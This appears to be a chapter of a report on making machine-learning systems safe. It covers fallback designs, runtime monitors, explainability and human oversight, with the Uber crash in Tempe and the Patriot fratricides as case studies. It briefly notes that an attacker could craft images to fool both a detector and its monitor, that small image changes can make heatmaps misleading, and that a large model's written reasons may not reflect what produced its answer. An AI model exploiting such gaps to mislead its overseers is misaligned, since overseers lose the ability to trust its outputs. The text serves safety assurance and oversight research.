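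Simplex handles bad control decisions well but bad perception much less well, because backup brakes cannot help a pedestrian whom neither the learned detector nor the decision module has detected. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so there may be no simple, verified detector to take over. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to perception and favours different algorithms or sensors over copies, because copies share faults. One option is to give the backup an easier task. Radar, for example, can detect that something is in the way even though it cannot recognise a pedestrian. SMIRK would miss fewer people if it braked for every radar object on a collision course, but ghost braking would increase.

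### What safety nets can certify

Christensen and colleagues use "safety net" for the correction tables in their 2026 study of aircraft collision avoidance, though the term sometimes means any backup. Because every known mistake is corrected in advance, the system does not need to detect unfamiliar inputs or estimate uncertainty.

The study examined how far a safety net could satisfy draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The agency asks developers for a measurable limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on training data, but acknowledges that statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks. A safety net avoids this problem because its corrections leave no errors at any point in the original table. The developers' check of every point also counts as verification against requirements. Even a bad network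 would pass, because a larger correction table would make up for its errors. This is the researchers' interpretation of the guidance, and EASA has not approved such a system.

Memory limits how far the approach can scale. In the vertical system, the networks' outputs were correct in 97.8 percent of situations on average, but the corrections for the rest took up 99.4 percent of the storage. The simplified horizontal table assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 120 knots, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Covering the full range would take about 1.2 billion entries for each horizontal network, compared with about 54,000 in the study.

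Another weakness is that the system rounds a real encounter to the nearest one in the table, whereas the original design blends the values of neighbouring entries. Safety nets are therefore a good route to certification when the correct answers already exist, fit in memory and change little between entries.

### When no fallback is safe

In the example at the start of this section, the fallback failed once in 1,000 uses. If it failed once in five uses, it would cause harm in 1 percent of all situations (5 percent × 20 percent), and the system would be slightly more dangerous than the component alone. A car can usually stop as its fallback, but stopping on a level crossing may be worse than driving on, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

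Designers can sometimes make a system check that it can continue safely while it still has a fallback. A car can wait to enter a crossing until its exit is clear, and an aircraft can require a stable runway detection while it is still high enough to climb away. Designers can also layer several fallbacks so that the system loses its abilities gradually. Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to understand the situation. Where none of this is possible, the remaining options are to exclude the situation from the operating domain or to require a level of reliability from the component itself that testing may be unable to show.

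### When the monitor is itself learned

A learned monitor needs its own training data, testing and operating domain, which is why Christensen and colleagues excluded such detectors when they derived domains from data. A second learned monitor watching the first would have the same needs. The monitor may also fail together with the component it watches, in which case the product e·m badly understates the risk. Using a model trained on different data, as Zimmermann and colleagues do with DINO, should make joint failures less likely, but they warn that an attacker might design an image to fool both models.

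A sensible compromise is to let both the learned monitor and a set of simple, verified checks trigger the fallback, but not to let the learned monitor cancel it. As long as the fallback is safe, a faulty learned monitor can then cause needless stops but cannot weaken the protection from the verified checks. The developers can claim credit for the extra errors the learned monitor catches only as far as their tests support the claim.

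### When false alarms wear people down

Even a low false-alarm rate can be intolerable when the monitor checks every image. At ten images a second, a 5 percent rate produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose a detector misses a person in one image in 1,000, and its monitor catches 90 percent of these misses. In 100,000 images, the monitor raises 90 justified alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real. People who notice this may start to ignore the monitor or switch it off, and then m, the share of misses that go uncaught, rises to 100 percent. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge. Aviation already has a milder form of the problem. Christensen and colleagues report that today's collision-avoidance system often gives pilots false alerts that add to their workload.

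People cannot ignore automatic responses in this way, but each false alarm then causes a needless stop or an abandoned landing. To reduce these, engineers can require the alarm to persist over several images before the system responds. At ten images per second, waiting for five takes half a second, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres. Waiting also does little to prevent responses to false alarms with a lasting cause, such as low sun.

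It makes more sense to decide how many false alarms users will accept, then measure how many failures the monitor catches at that setting. *RAPT* (2026), a study of monitors for humanoid robots, allowed false alarms in only 0.5 percent of runs. Several methods that separated normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall caught far fewer problems under this limit. A developer who reports only the overall score could therefore choose a monitor that performs poorly when false alarms are rare enough for users to leave it on.

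## Explanations and traceability

An alarm from a runtime monitor shows that an answer may be wrong, but not why. The reason matters most when a network has learned something false that its own test data cannot expose. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They did well on held-out X-rays from the same collection but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks trained on a second collection, from a single region, also did badly on outside images. The researchers concluded that the networks probably relied on features that revealed where an X-ray came from, since networks that had learned real signs of disease should also work on X-rays from other hospitals.

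Suppose one of these features is a metal letter that technicians at one hospital place in the corner of each X-ray, and most of the COVID-19 training cases came from that hospital. The network now reports COVID-19 in a healthy patient there. Engineers and auditors need to find the cause and identify the other patients it affects, and they can spend weeks on it. The doctor has to decide within minutes whether to believe the result. If unnecessary treatment harms the patient, an investigator has to establish what the network received, what it reported and what the doctor did next.

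### The European definition

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application arrives at its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. The guidance distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want detailed insight into the system's inner workings. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, who need only the information that helps them do their job.

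Grouping engineers with investigators hides the fact that engineers can run the network on any image as often as necessary, while investigators start with a single event and can study only what someone recorded.

How much explanation a pilot needs depends on the system's role, and the explanation should be brief when the pilot has little time. EASA sees no need for new explanations in an improved display of nearby traffic, but a system that recommends a diversion airport has to give the pilot grounds for judging the recommendation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says it intends the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning. A fully autonomous flight has no pilot to inform, but engineers and investigators still need explanations. This case is becoming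 less hypothetical, since the draft guidance that EASA (2026) published in June covers operations with no human user present.

### What each method delivers

The most complete explanation is a model simple enough to read. A model that predicts the risk from pneumonia might add up points, with each term in brackets equal to 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if not:

risk score = 3 × (over 65) + 2 × (low blood pressure) − 1 × (asthma)

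When a model is just a formula that gives each input a weight, a doctor can read it directly. A minus sign on the weight for asthma shows that the model treats asthma as protective, which is the mistake in the Royal Society's pneumonia example. This works only when there are few inputs and each is meaningful. An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would need a million weights, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Publishing a network's code does not help much either because, as the Royal Society points out, the code alone does not show which features of the data the trained model relies on.

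Engineers can also divide a task into stages whose results people can read. One network could outline the lungs, another could measure cloudy areas inside the outline, and a simple rule could turn the measurements into a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, an engineer can see which stage caused the error. In the X-ray example, the outline would also exclude the metal letter, so the letter could no longer affect the result. However, each network remains opaque, and the second could still respond to the contrast of a particular hospital's scanner.

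Other methods leave the network as it is and fit an explanation afterwards. An engineer can cover parts of the X-ray and record how the network's confidence in COVID-19 changes:

| Parts covered | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Metal letter | 0.30 |
| Lungs | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.25 |

A simple formula reproduces all four results:

confidence ≈ 0.25 + 0.60 × (letter visible) + 0.05 × (lungs visible)

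In this local approximation, the letter matters twelve times as much as the lungs. The approximation describes the network's behaviour only for variations of one X-ray, and it can be wrong even for those. If the image contained two letters and either alone was enough to produce the network's output, covering each in turn would not change that output, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that neither letter mattered.

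A heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours each part of an image according to its influence on the output. The simplest kind measures how much the output f changes when the value xᵢ of a pixel changes very slightly:

importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, computes its heatmap on a coarser grid inside the network. For the X-ray, a good heatmap would highlight the corner with the letter. But a heatmap only shows which parts of the image affected the network's output. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease or to the scanner's contrast.

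Attribution to training data looks for the examples that taught the network its answer. In principle, the influence of a training example z on the result for an image x is the difference that leaving it out would make:

influence of z = f(x), trained with z − f(x), trained without z

Measuring each training example's influence exactly would mean retraining the network once for every example. Engineers have to approximate when datasets are as large as the one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. If the most influential examples for the healthy patient all come from the same hospital, an engineer has a strong clue, provided someone recorded where each X-ray came from. The COVID-19 researchers want dataset builders to report such details routinely.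 In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar requirement to document the path from raw data to each finished version of a model, so that engineers can trace an anomaly to its cause.

The National Academies compare heatmaps and attribution to debuggers, the tools programmers use to find faults in code. Heatmaps and attribution can reveal that a network relies on an accidental pattern, such as a letter on X-rays that correlates with disease, but they take a lot of human labour, and the committee wants methods that scale better. Once engineers know about the letter, they can crop it out or collect X-rays in which it appears equally often with and without disease. For safety-critical systems, the committee has the more ambitious goal of guaranteeing that everything the network has learned reflects a real cause. Methods for this often need controlled experiments, such as taking X-rays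 of the same patients with and without the letter, which may be hard to arrange.

Researchers can also inspect a feature inside a network by finding or generating the images that activate it most strongly. If every top image for a feature contains a metal letter, they can switch the feature off and see whether the diagnosis changes. This can expose a shortcut before it harms a patient. Finding one such feature does not rule out others, because a network may spread what it has learned over many features with no obvious meaning.

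### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network does. For a heatmap, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, takes this to mean that the map marks every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. Visual inspection is a poor test of faithfulness because a heatmap centred on the lungs looks right to a radiologist even when it is unfaithful, as it would be if the network had relied on a metal letter in the image.

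Heatmaps meant to explain a network's output do not always reflect what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced sanity checks, which compare a trained network's heatmap with the one produced after its parameters are replaced with random numbers. The two should look very different, because the randomized network has lost what it learned, but with some methods they did not. Such heatmaps may only trace the edges in the image, which are there whatever the network has learned. Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that heatmaps ranked as most important and trained new networks on what was left. By this test, several methods did hardly better than a random ranking.

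Researchers now often check heatmaps with deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they remove pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and track the network's confidence. If the map correctly ranks the metal letter first, confidence in COVID-19 falls from 0.90 to 0.30 almost immediately. If it ranks the lungs first, confidence stays near 0.85 until the test reaches the letter. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should raise confidence quickly.

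*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied both tests to 200 images of hands, with a random map for comparison. The Grad-CAM++ method produced maps that fitted tightly around the fingers, while ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of the background. The researchers judged that the ordinary Grad-CAM maps described their network better, because the network used evidence from the whole hand. These maps also passed a sanity check, becoming almost uniform when the researchers randomised the last part of the network. But each cell of the map covered 16 by 16 pixels, which was too coarse to separate the fingers. On an X-ray, a cell of that size might not separate a small shadow from the rib next to it.

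According to the breast MRI study, the results of these tests depend on how large the removed patches are, what replaces them, and whether the researchers track confidence in the network's own answer or in the correct one. Black patches, for instance, can confuse a network that has never seen any, and its confidence may then drop for reasons unrelated to the map. Earlier researchers found that changes to an image too small to see can alter its heatmap, so someone could tamper with the image to produce a misleading explanation.

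Another common way to score heatmaps is to check whether they highlight the object that people have outlined. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains why this score doesn't measure how faithfully a map shows what the network used. A map can highlight the right object even though the network relied on the background, and a faithful map scores badly when the network did use the background. In the X-ray example, this score would penalise the only map that exposed the fault. A developer who chooses a method by this score may end up with heatmaps that make a faulty network look sound.

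### Large models' stated reasoning

Large models can generate written explanations of their outputs. A model that combines images and language might cite patchy shadows in both lungs, which is much easier for a doctor to use than a heatmap. But the explanation is another output of the model, and the shadows may have played no part in the diagnosis. Written explanations can be tested in a similar way to heatmaps. If covering the metal letter in the image reverses the diagnosis, an explanation that mentions only shadows has left out the real cause.

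*Saliency-R1* (2026) tries to tie the reasoning of such models more closely to the image by rewarding them during training when their saliency maps highlight the right regions. The researchers tested the effect by adding random noise to either the main objects in test images or the background. Compared with the original model, the trained model lost more accuracy when the noise covered the objects and less when it covered the background, so it had come to rely more on the objects. The noise test is better evidence than an improved heatmap because it measures the answers directly. But it does not establish that the written reasons produced a given answer, which a safety case relying on those reasons would need to show.

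### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review from 2026, found that doctors generally liked heatmaps and similar explanations, which 72.5 percent of the studies used. The more rigorous studies were less favourable. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons correctly diagnosed 82.5 percent of cases on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a heatmap, so almost all the benefit came from the prediction. When an explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time.

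*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a 2025 study in which 76 dermatologists judged possible skin cancers with AI predictions alone and with added explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason. The explanations raised their average accuracy from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, with cancers and harmless cases weighted equally. If explanations had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 77 such studies. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of these individual changes are probably noise, but a manufacturer could not promise that an explanation would help any particular doctor.

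The two studies involved different diseases, so they cannot settle whether explanations in a specialist's own terms work better than heatmaps. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues more generally that an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains useful information that the person does not already have. The paper reanalyses two experiments with text. When people had to spot deceptive writing, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. When they had to decide whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little they could not see for themselves, and their decisions hardly improved. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that provide the information they missed.

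The X-ray example fits this account. A radiologist already looks at the lungs, so a heatmap that highlights them adds little beyond reassurance, but one that highlights the corner of the image is very useful because it shows that the result is probably worthless. A fair trial of explanations therefore has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes such a trial, in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. By contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting people's incomes in which explanations listing the important features tended to make people follow wrong predictions more often. This is one form of the excessive trust that designers of human oversight have to deal with.

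### Understandable models or demonstrated performance

Reviewers disagree about how much explainability to require. Some hold that people must be able to understand any model in a critical role. EASA calls explainability a key property of every safety-related AI system, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants the effects of autonomous weapons to be explainable. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* cites a review in which an accurate but opaque system is acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk treatment requires a full, interpretable justification.

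The X-ray networks are good evidence for this position because they did well on held-out data despite a serious fault. The Royal Society adds that understanding a model helps people predict how it will behave in untested situations.

Others consider demonstrated performance more important. The Royal Society itself acknowledges that opaque models such as neural networks are often more accurate than readable rules, so a hospital that insists on a readable model may miss more disease. It also notes that human judgment can be opaque, and that the important question may be whether the machine improves on existing practice, for example by reducing road deaths. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, objects that most explanation methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is. It favors telling clinicians what the system is for, what its limits are, how uncertain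 its outputs are and what evidence supports it.

The evidence supports this criticism of explanations more strongly than it supports confidence in testing. Tests on images from outside hospitals exposed the X-ray fault without anyone looking inside the networks, but only because the researchers had images that lacked the shortcut.

When a task relies on a few meaningful measurements, as the pneumonia score does, a readable model may perform about as well as a neural network, in which case there is little reason to accept an opaque one. For recognising pedestrians or reading X-rays, nobody has a readable model of comparable accuracy, so requiring one would amount to banning machine learning from the task. A regulator could sensibly require developers to use explanation methods to search for faults, but should not accept a plausible heatmap as evidence that there are none. EASA (2026) allows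 for this approach by asking for a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency also expects extra safety measures where developers cannot fully understand a model's logic.

### Recording what the system did

A recording preserves the facts of an accident even when nobody can fully explain the network. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as it operates. The data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify unexpected behaviour, and should include the results of the runtime checks on the operating domain and on the system's confidence. In an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power, and investigators need tools to find it, read it and convert its data into a readable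 form. The learned system does not have to do the recording, and EASA often prefers a separate recorder.

If the network is frozen, investigators can also replay the event, cover the metal letter or brighten a dark road, and see whether the error disappears. This does not fully explain the network, but it can show what would have prevented the accident, which is what investigators most need to know.

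To replay a network's behaviour, investigators need the exact version of the network, any information it had kept from earlier images, and hardware that rounds numbers in the same way. If the network was still learning, they also need its parameters from that moment. Storing the images is also difficult. A camera that takes ten colour images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels every second produces about 108 gigabytes an hour without compression. Compression saves space but changes the pixels slightly, which can be enough to make an error disappear from the replay.

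Recordings are also useful before an accident. EASA wants airlines and other operators to use them to monitor day-to-day safety, and manufacturers to use them to check whether inputs are drifting from the conditions they designed for. In the X-ray example, a log of results by hospital could show one hospital reporting far more COVID-19 than its neighbours. Someone could then investigate the difference without an explanation of the network.

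Investigators need to know how the user responded to a system, as well as its inputs and outputs. For example, the same X-ray result could have harmed a patient because the doctor believed it, or because the doctor doubted it and had no time to check. EASA therefore also asks for enough data to show when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down, which may mean recording voices or filming people at their workstations.

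## Human oversight

Human oversight takes knowledge, time and authority. How much of each a person needs depends on the tasks the system's designers have left to them. A doctor who has no time to check an AI diagnosis, for example, cannot oversee the system that made it, even if the hospital holds the doctor responsible for the result.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Designers can require a person to approve each action before the system takes it, which Hawley (2017) calls in-the-loop control in *Patriot Wars*. For example, the Patriot air defence system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode in which it does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. The operator has to know what the target is, preferably from a source other than the software that proposes to fire, or the approval adds no independent check. There must also be time to wait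 for the operator's decision, and the operator needs the authority to refuse without first proving the software wrong.

In supervisory, or on-the-loop, control, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In the Patriot missile system's automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so a distracted or slow operator can let through a shot that would not have been fired in semi-automatic mode. A supervisor has to know what the system is about to do and how it tends to fail, and must keep that knowledge current through long periods when nothing happens. The time available to step in runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when a correction still works. The supervisor must have the authority to take control immediately, without asking anyone.

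A person can also set limits beforehand and leave the system to work within them. Uber did this with a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber allowed the car to drive itself only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles per hour, and never in heavy rain or snow. Whoever sets such limits needs to know where the system works and what it will encounter there. They have days or weeks to decide, but they need authority over the whole deployment, which a driver or operator rarely has. This approach doesn't depend on anyone's reactions, but mistakes in the limits may go unnoticed. Uber's limits allowed the car onto city streets at night, although its software could not anticipate people crossing outside a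 crosswalk.

AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer, and people can also check their work afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats such auditing as one of three oversight practices, along with real-time monitoring and steering. An audit can find a wrong figure before anyone uses it, but it cannot undo a collision. The military debate centres on two phrases, "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy and "meaningful human control" in the treaty talks, but neither by itself specifies which of these arrangements to use.

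### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The fullest legal statement of the duty is in the EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages and exempts military systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

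Human oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness. A provider should therefore not be able to substitute an attentive human for an accurate detector.

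The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

Article 14 then lists five abilities that overseers must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Doctors using the network that looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays would have to be able to understand what it can and cannot do, including its weakness on images from other hospitals, and notice when it behaves oddly. They would have to be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. They would have to be able to interpret the network's output correctly, including its confidence scores. They would have to be free to reverse a result or not use the network for a case. They would also have to be able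 to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises the deployer's own duties under Article 26 as ensuring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

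Article 14 covers the knowledge and authority overseers need well, but it doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to intervene. The word "effectively" implies that they must be able to do so soon enough, but a provider could supply a stop button and a manual without measuring how long people take to use the button. The article requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than showing that people resist it. A stop button is useful only if the system has a safe state to stop in.

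### Two seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
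| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, bringing her into an attentive driver's normal view |
| 2.0 | Last moment for a driver to brake fully and stop in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

An attentive driver had 1.9 seconds between seeing Herzberg and having to brake. If noticing her, understanding that she is walking into the car's path, and pressing the brake each take half a second, the driver has 0.4 seconds to spare. The NTSB's limit is cautious, and the usual formula for stopping distance gives about 2.6 seconds, or 1.1 to spare. Either margin is small for a supervisor, who, unlike an ordinary driver, also has to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself.

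The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for anyone who needed 1.5 seconds to react. The car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg. At its speed on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking, so in theory the system could just have stopped it by braking instantly.

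Uber had ruled that response out. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so they made the software delay hard braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, so the human supervisor had in effect replaced an automatic safeguard. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

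The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that comes with watching a machine that rarely fails. Research it cites found that people detect failures less well when failures are rarer, so making a system more reliable can make people worse at monitoring it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had cut staffing from two operators per car to one. Supervisors seldom looked at the video recordings of the operators.

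### A minute with Patriot

Air defence usually allows more time. Iraq's short-range Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes, according to a class presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), but crews can use only part of that. Suppose they have 90 seconds between the radar establishing a track and the last moment to launch an interceptor. If an operator takes 10 seconds to notice the track, 30 to check it against other information and 5 to act, each missile takes 45 seconds and one operator can deal with two. Ten missiles at once would take 450 seconds. Hawley accepts that, for this reason, a mass attack requires a high degree of automation.

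Patriot batteries faced few enemy missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, unlike in a mass attack. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site, so people without such automation were also making identification errors.

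The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the contributing causes included a failure of the device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, some thirty times as long as a driver had in Tempe. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but they had learned to react quickly and trust the software. The Defense Science Board also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters, and extra time helps little when a crew's only source of information is the system that misclassified the aircraft.

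Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. In automatic mode, the order made a launcher fire. There was no missile at the predicted position, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure.

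An Army general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant for that long.

### An experiment on automation bias

Accident reports cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody investigates when things go well. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 seconds to look, or 7 at the harder level.

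After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The correctness of the advice was randomized. A control group received no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts a 20 percent chance for people with the least background in AI, a peak of 25 percent for people with a little more, and 16 percent for people with the most. The last figure is the least certain because few participants had much background. Participants switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described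 as well tested.

Switching to follow advice can be right or wrong, so a better measure counts only the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with the least AI background, so advice hurt them about as often as it helped. For those with the most AI background, nearly 70 percent were improvements. This suggests that some knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, though people with that knowledge may also differ in other ways. The participants were members of the public facing no danger, and the experiment lasted ten rounds, so it provides little evidence about how months of working with a reliable system affect a trained crew.

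### Overseeing AI agents

Overseeing an agent can pose a different difficulty, because the overseer may have to check a long record of steps that look reasonable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants using the usual display, a wordy list of everything the agent had done, missed small errors that had large effects. Passi and Singh point out that agents work fast and can act on many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread before anyone sees it.

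People may oversee a system better by taking part in its work than by reading about it afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* describes Pista, a tool that lets people inspect and change each step of a spreadsheet agent's work. Sixteen people tried both Pista and an ordinary agent. With Pista, they found errors that a later review would have missed, and they understood the task better. The study was small, and its result may not apply to cars, which can't pause for the user as a spreadsheet agent can. Still, the result fits the Patriot cases, in which crews had little involvement in the software's reasoning until it presented them with a target.

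### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that an overseer who has little chance of preventing an accident mainly serves to take the blame for it. Hawley says that the US military has long required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it. He says officials treat the requirement as met even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

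The Tempe crash drew the same complaint. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety practices as contributing factors. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the operator had completed the route 72 times without incident and that a loss of vigilance was inevitable.

The objection is partly right. The operator chose to watch television, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to react. But Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention, and it had designed the car so that a lapse could be fatal. Replacing the operator would not have changed that design. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and it addressed its recommendations to Uber, regulators and the states. The military did not always blame the crew either. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported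 that investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case.

Researchers also disagree about which part of the organisation failed. Hawley emphasises poor training and the Army's excessive trust in Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead blames the distance between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the malfunction. The Defense Science Board called for changes to the software and displays as well as to training, which supports parts of both accounts.

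### Making oversight work

Training is the usual remedy. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases that force them to question the system, instead of repeating drills until they qualify. After 2003 the Army added cases like the two shootings to its courses and taught operators how to query Patriot's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, operators made the same kinds of mistake.

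Training cannot make up for a confusing interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it gives operators few chances to influence a decision. In the F-18 case, a separate command to fire would have let the officer prepare the launchers without shooting.

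Managers can also limit operators' workload. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system warned the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also changed the car so that it could predict that people might cross outside crosswalks and would brake hard even when it could only soften a crash. These changes to the car protect pedestrians even if both operators are distracted.

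Developers have to test the person and the machine together to find out whether any of this works. They can plant failures in a simulator and record how many the person catches, how quickly, and how often the person overrides the machine when it is right. By the 3/n rule, a crew that catches all of 30 planted failures has shown with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. Even that is optimistic, because 30 failures in a week of tests will keep people much more alert than one in a year of service, and testing at the real rate is impractical. Observing people at work, as Uber could have done with its cameras before the crash, gives better evidence of everyday attention.

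Such tests should also measure how well the machine performs alone. The neurosurgeons in the heatmap study diagnosed more cases correctly with an AI prediction than without one, but that comparison cannot show whether they did better than the AI.

### When a person helps

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases. A person catches a share d of these errors but also wrongly overrides a share w of the correct answers. The combined error rate is:

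e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·w

If a machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, a person who catches half of its errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct answers would cut the error rate to 6.8 percent. If the machine is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the same person would raise the error rate to about 2 percent, twenty times the machine's own rate. The person stops being useful when the machine's error rate falls below about 4 percent. Complacency makes this worse, because the share of errors a person catches tends to fall as the machine improves.

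The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they rarely are. Someone who can only stop a delivery robot does little harm by stopping it unnecessarily, so even an unreliable overseer may be worth having. But an overseer can make things much worse if they can order a missile launch, or if engineers limit automatic braking because an overseer is present. Human oversight helps most when the overseer has information the machine lacks and enough time to use it, as an air defence officer would with a reliable list of friendly flights.

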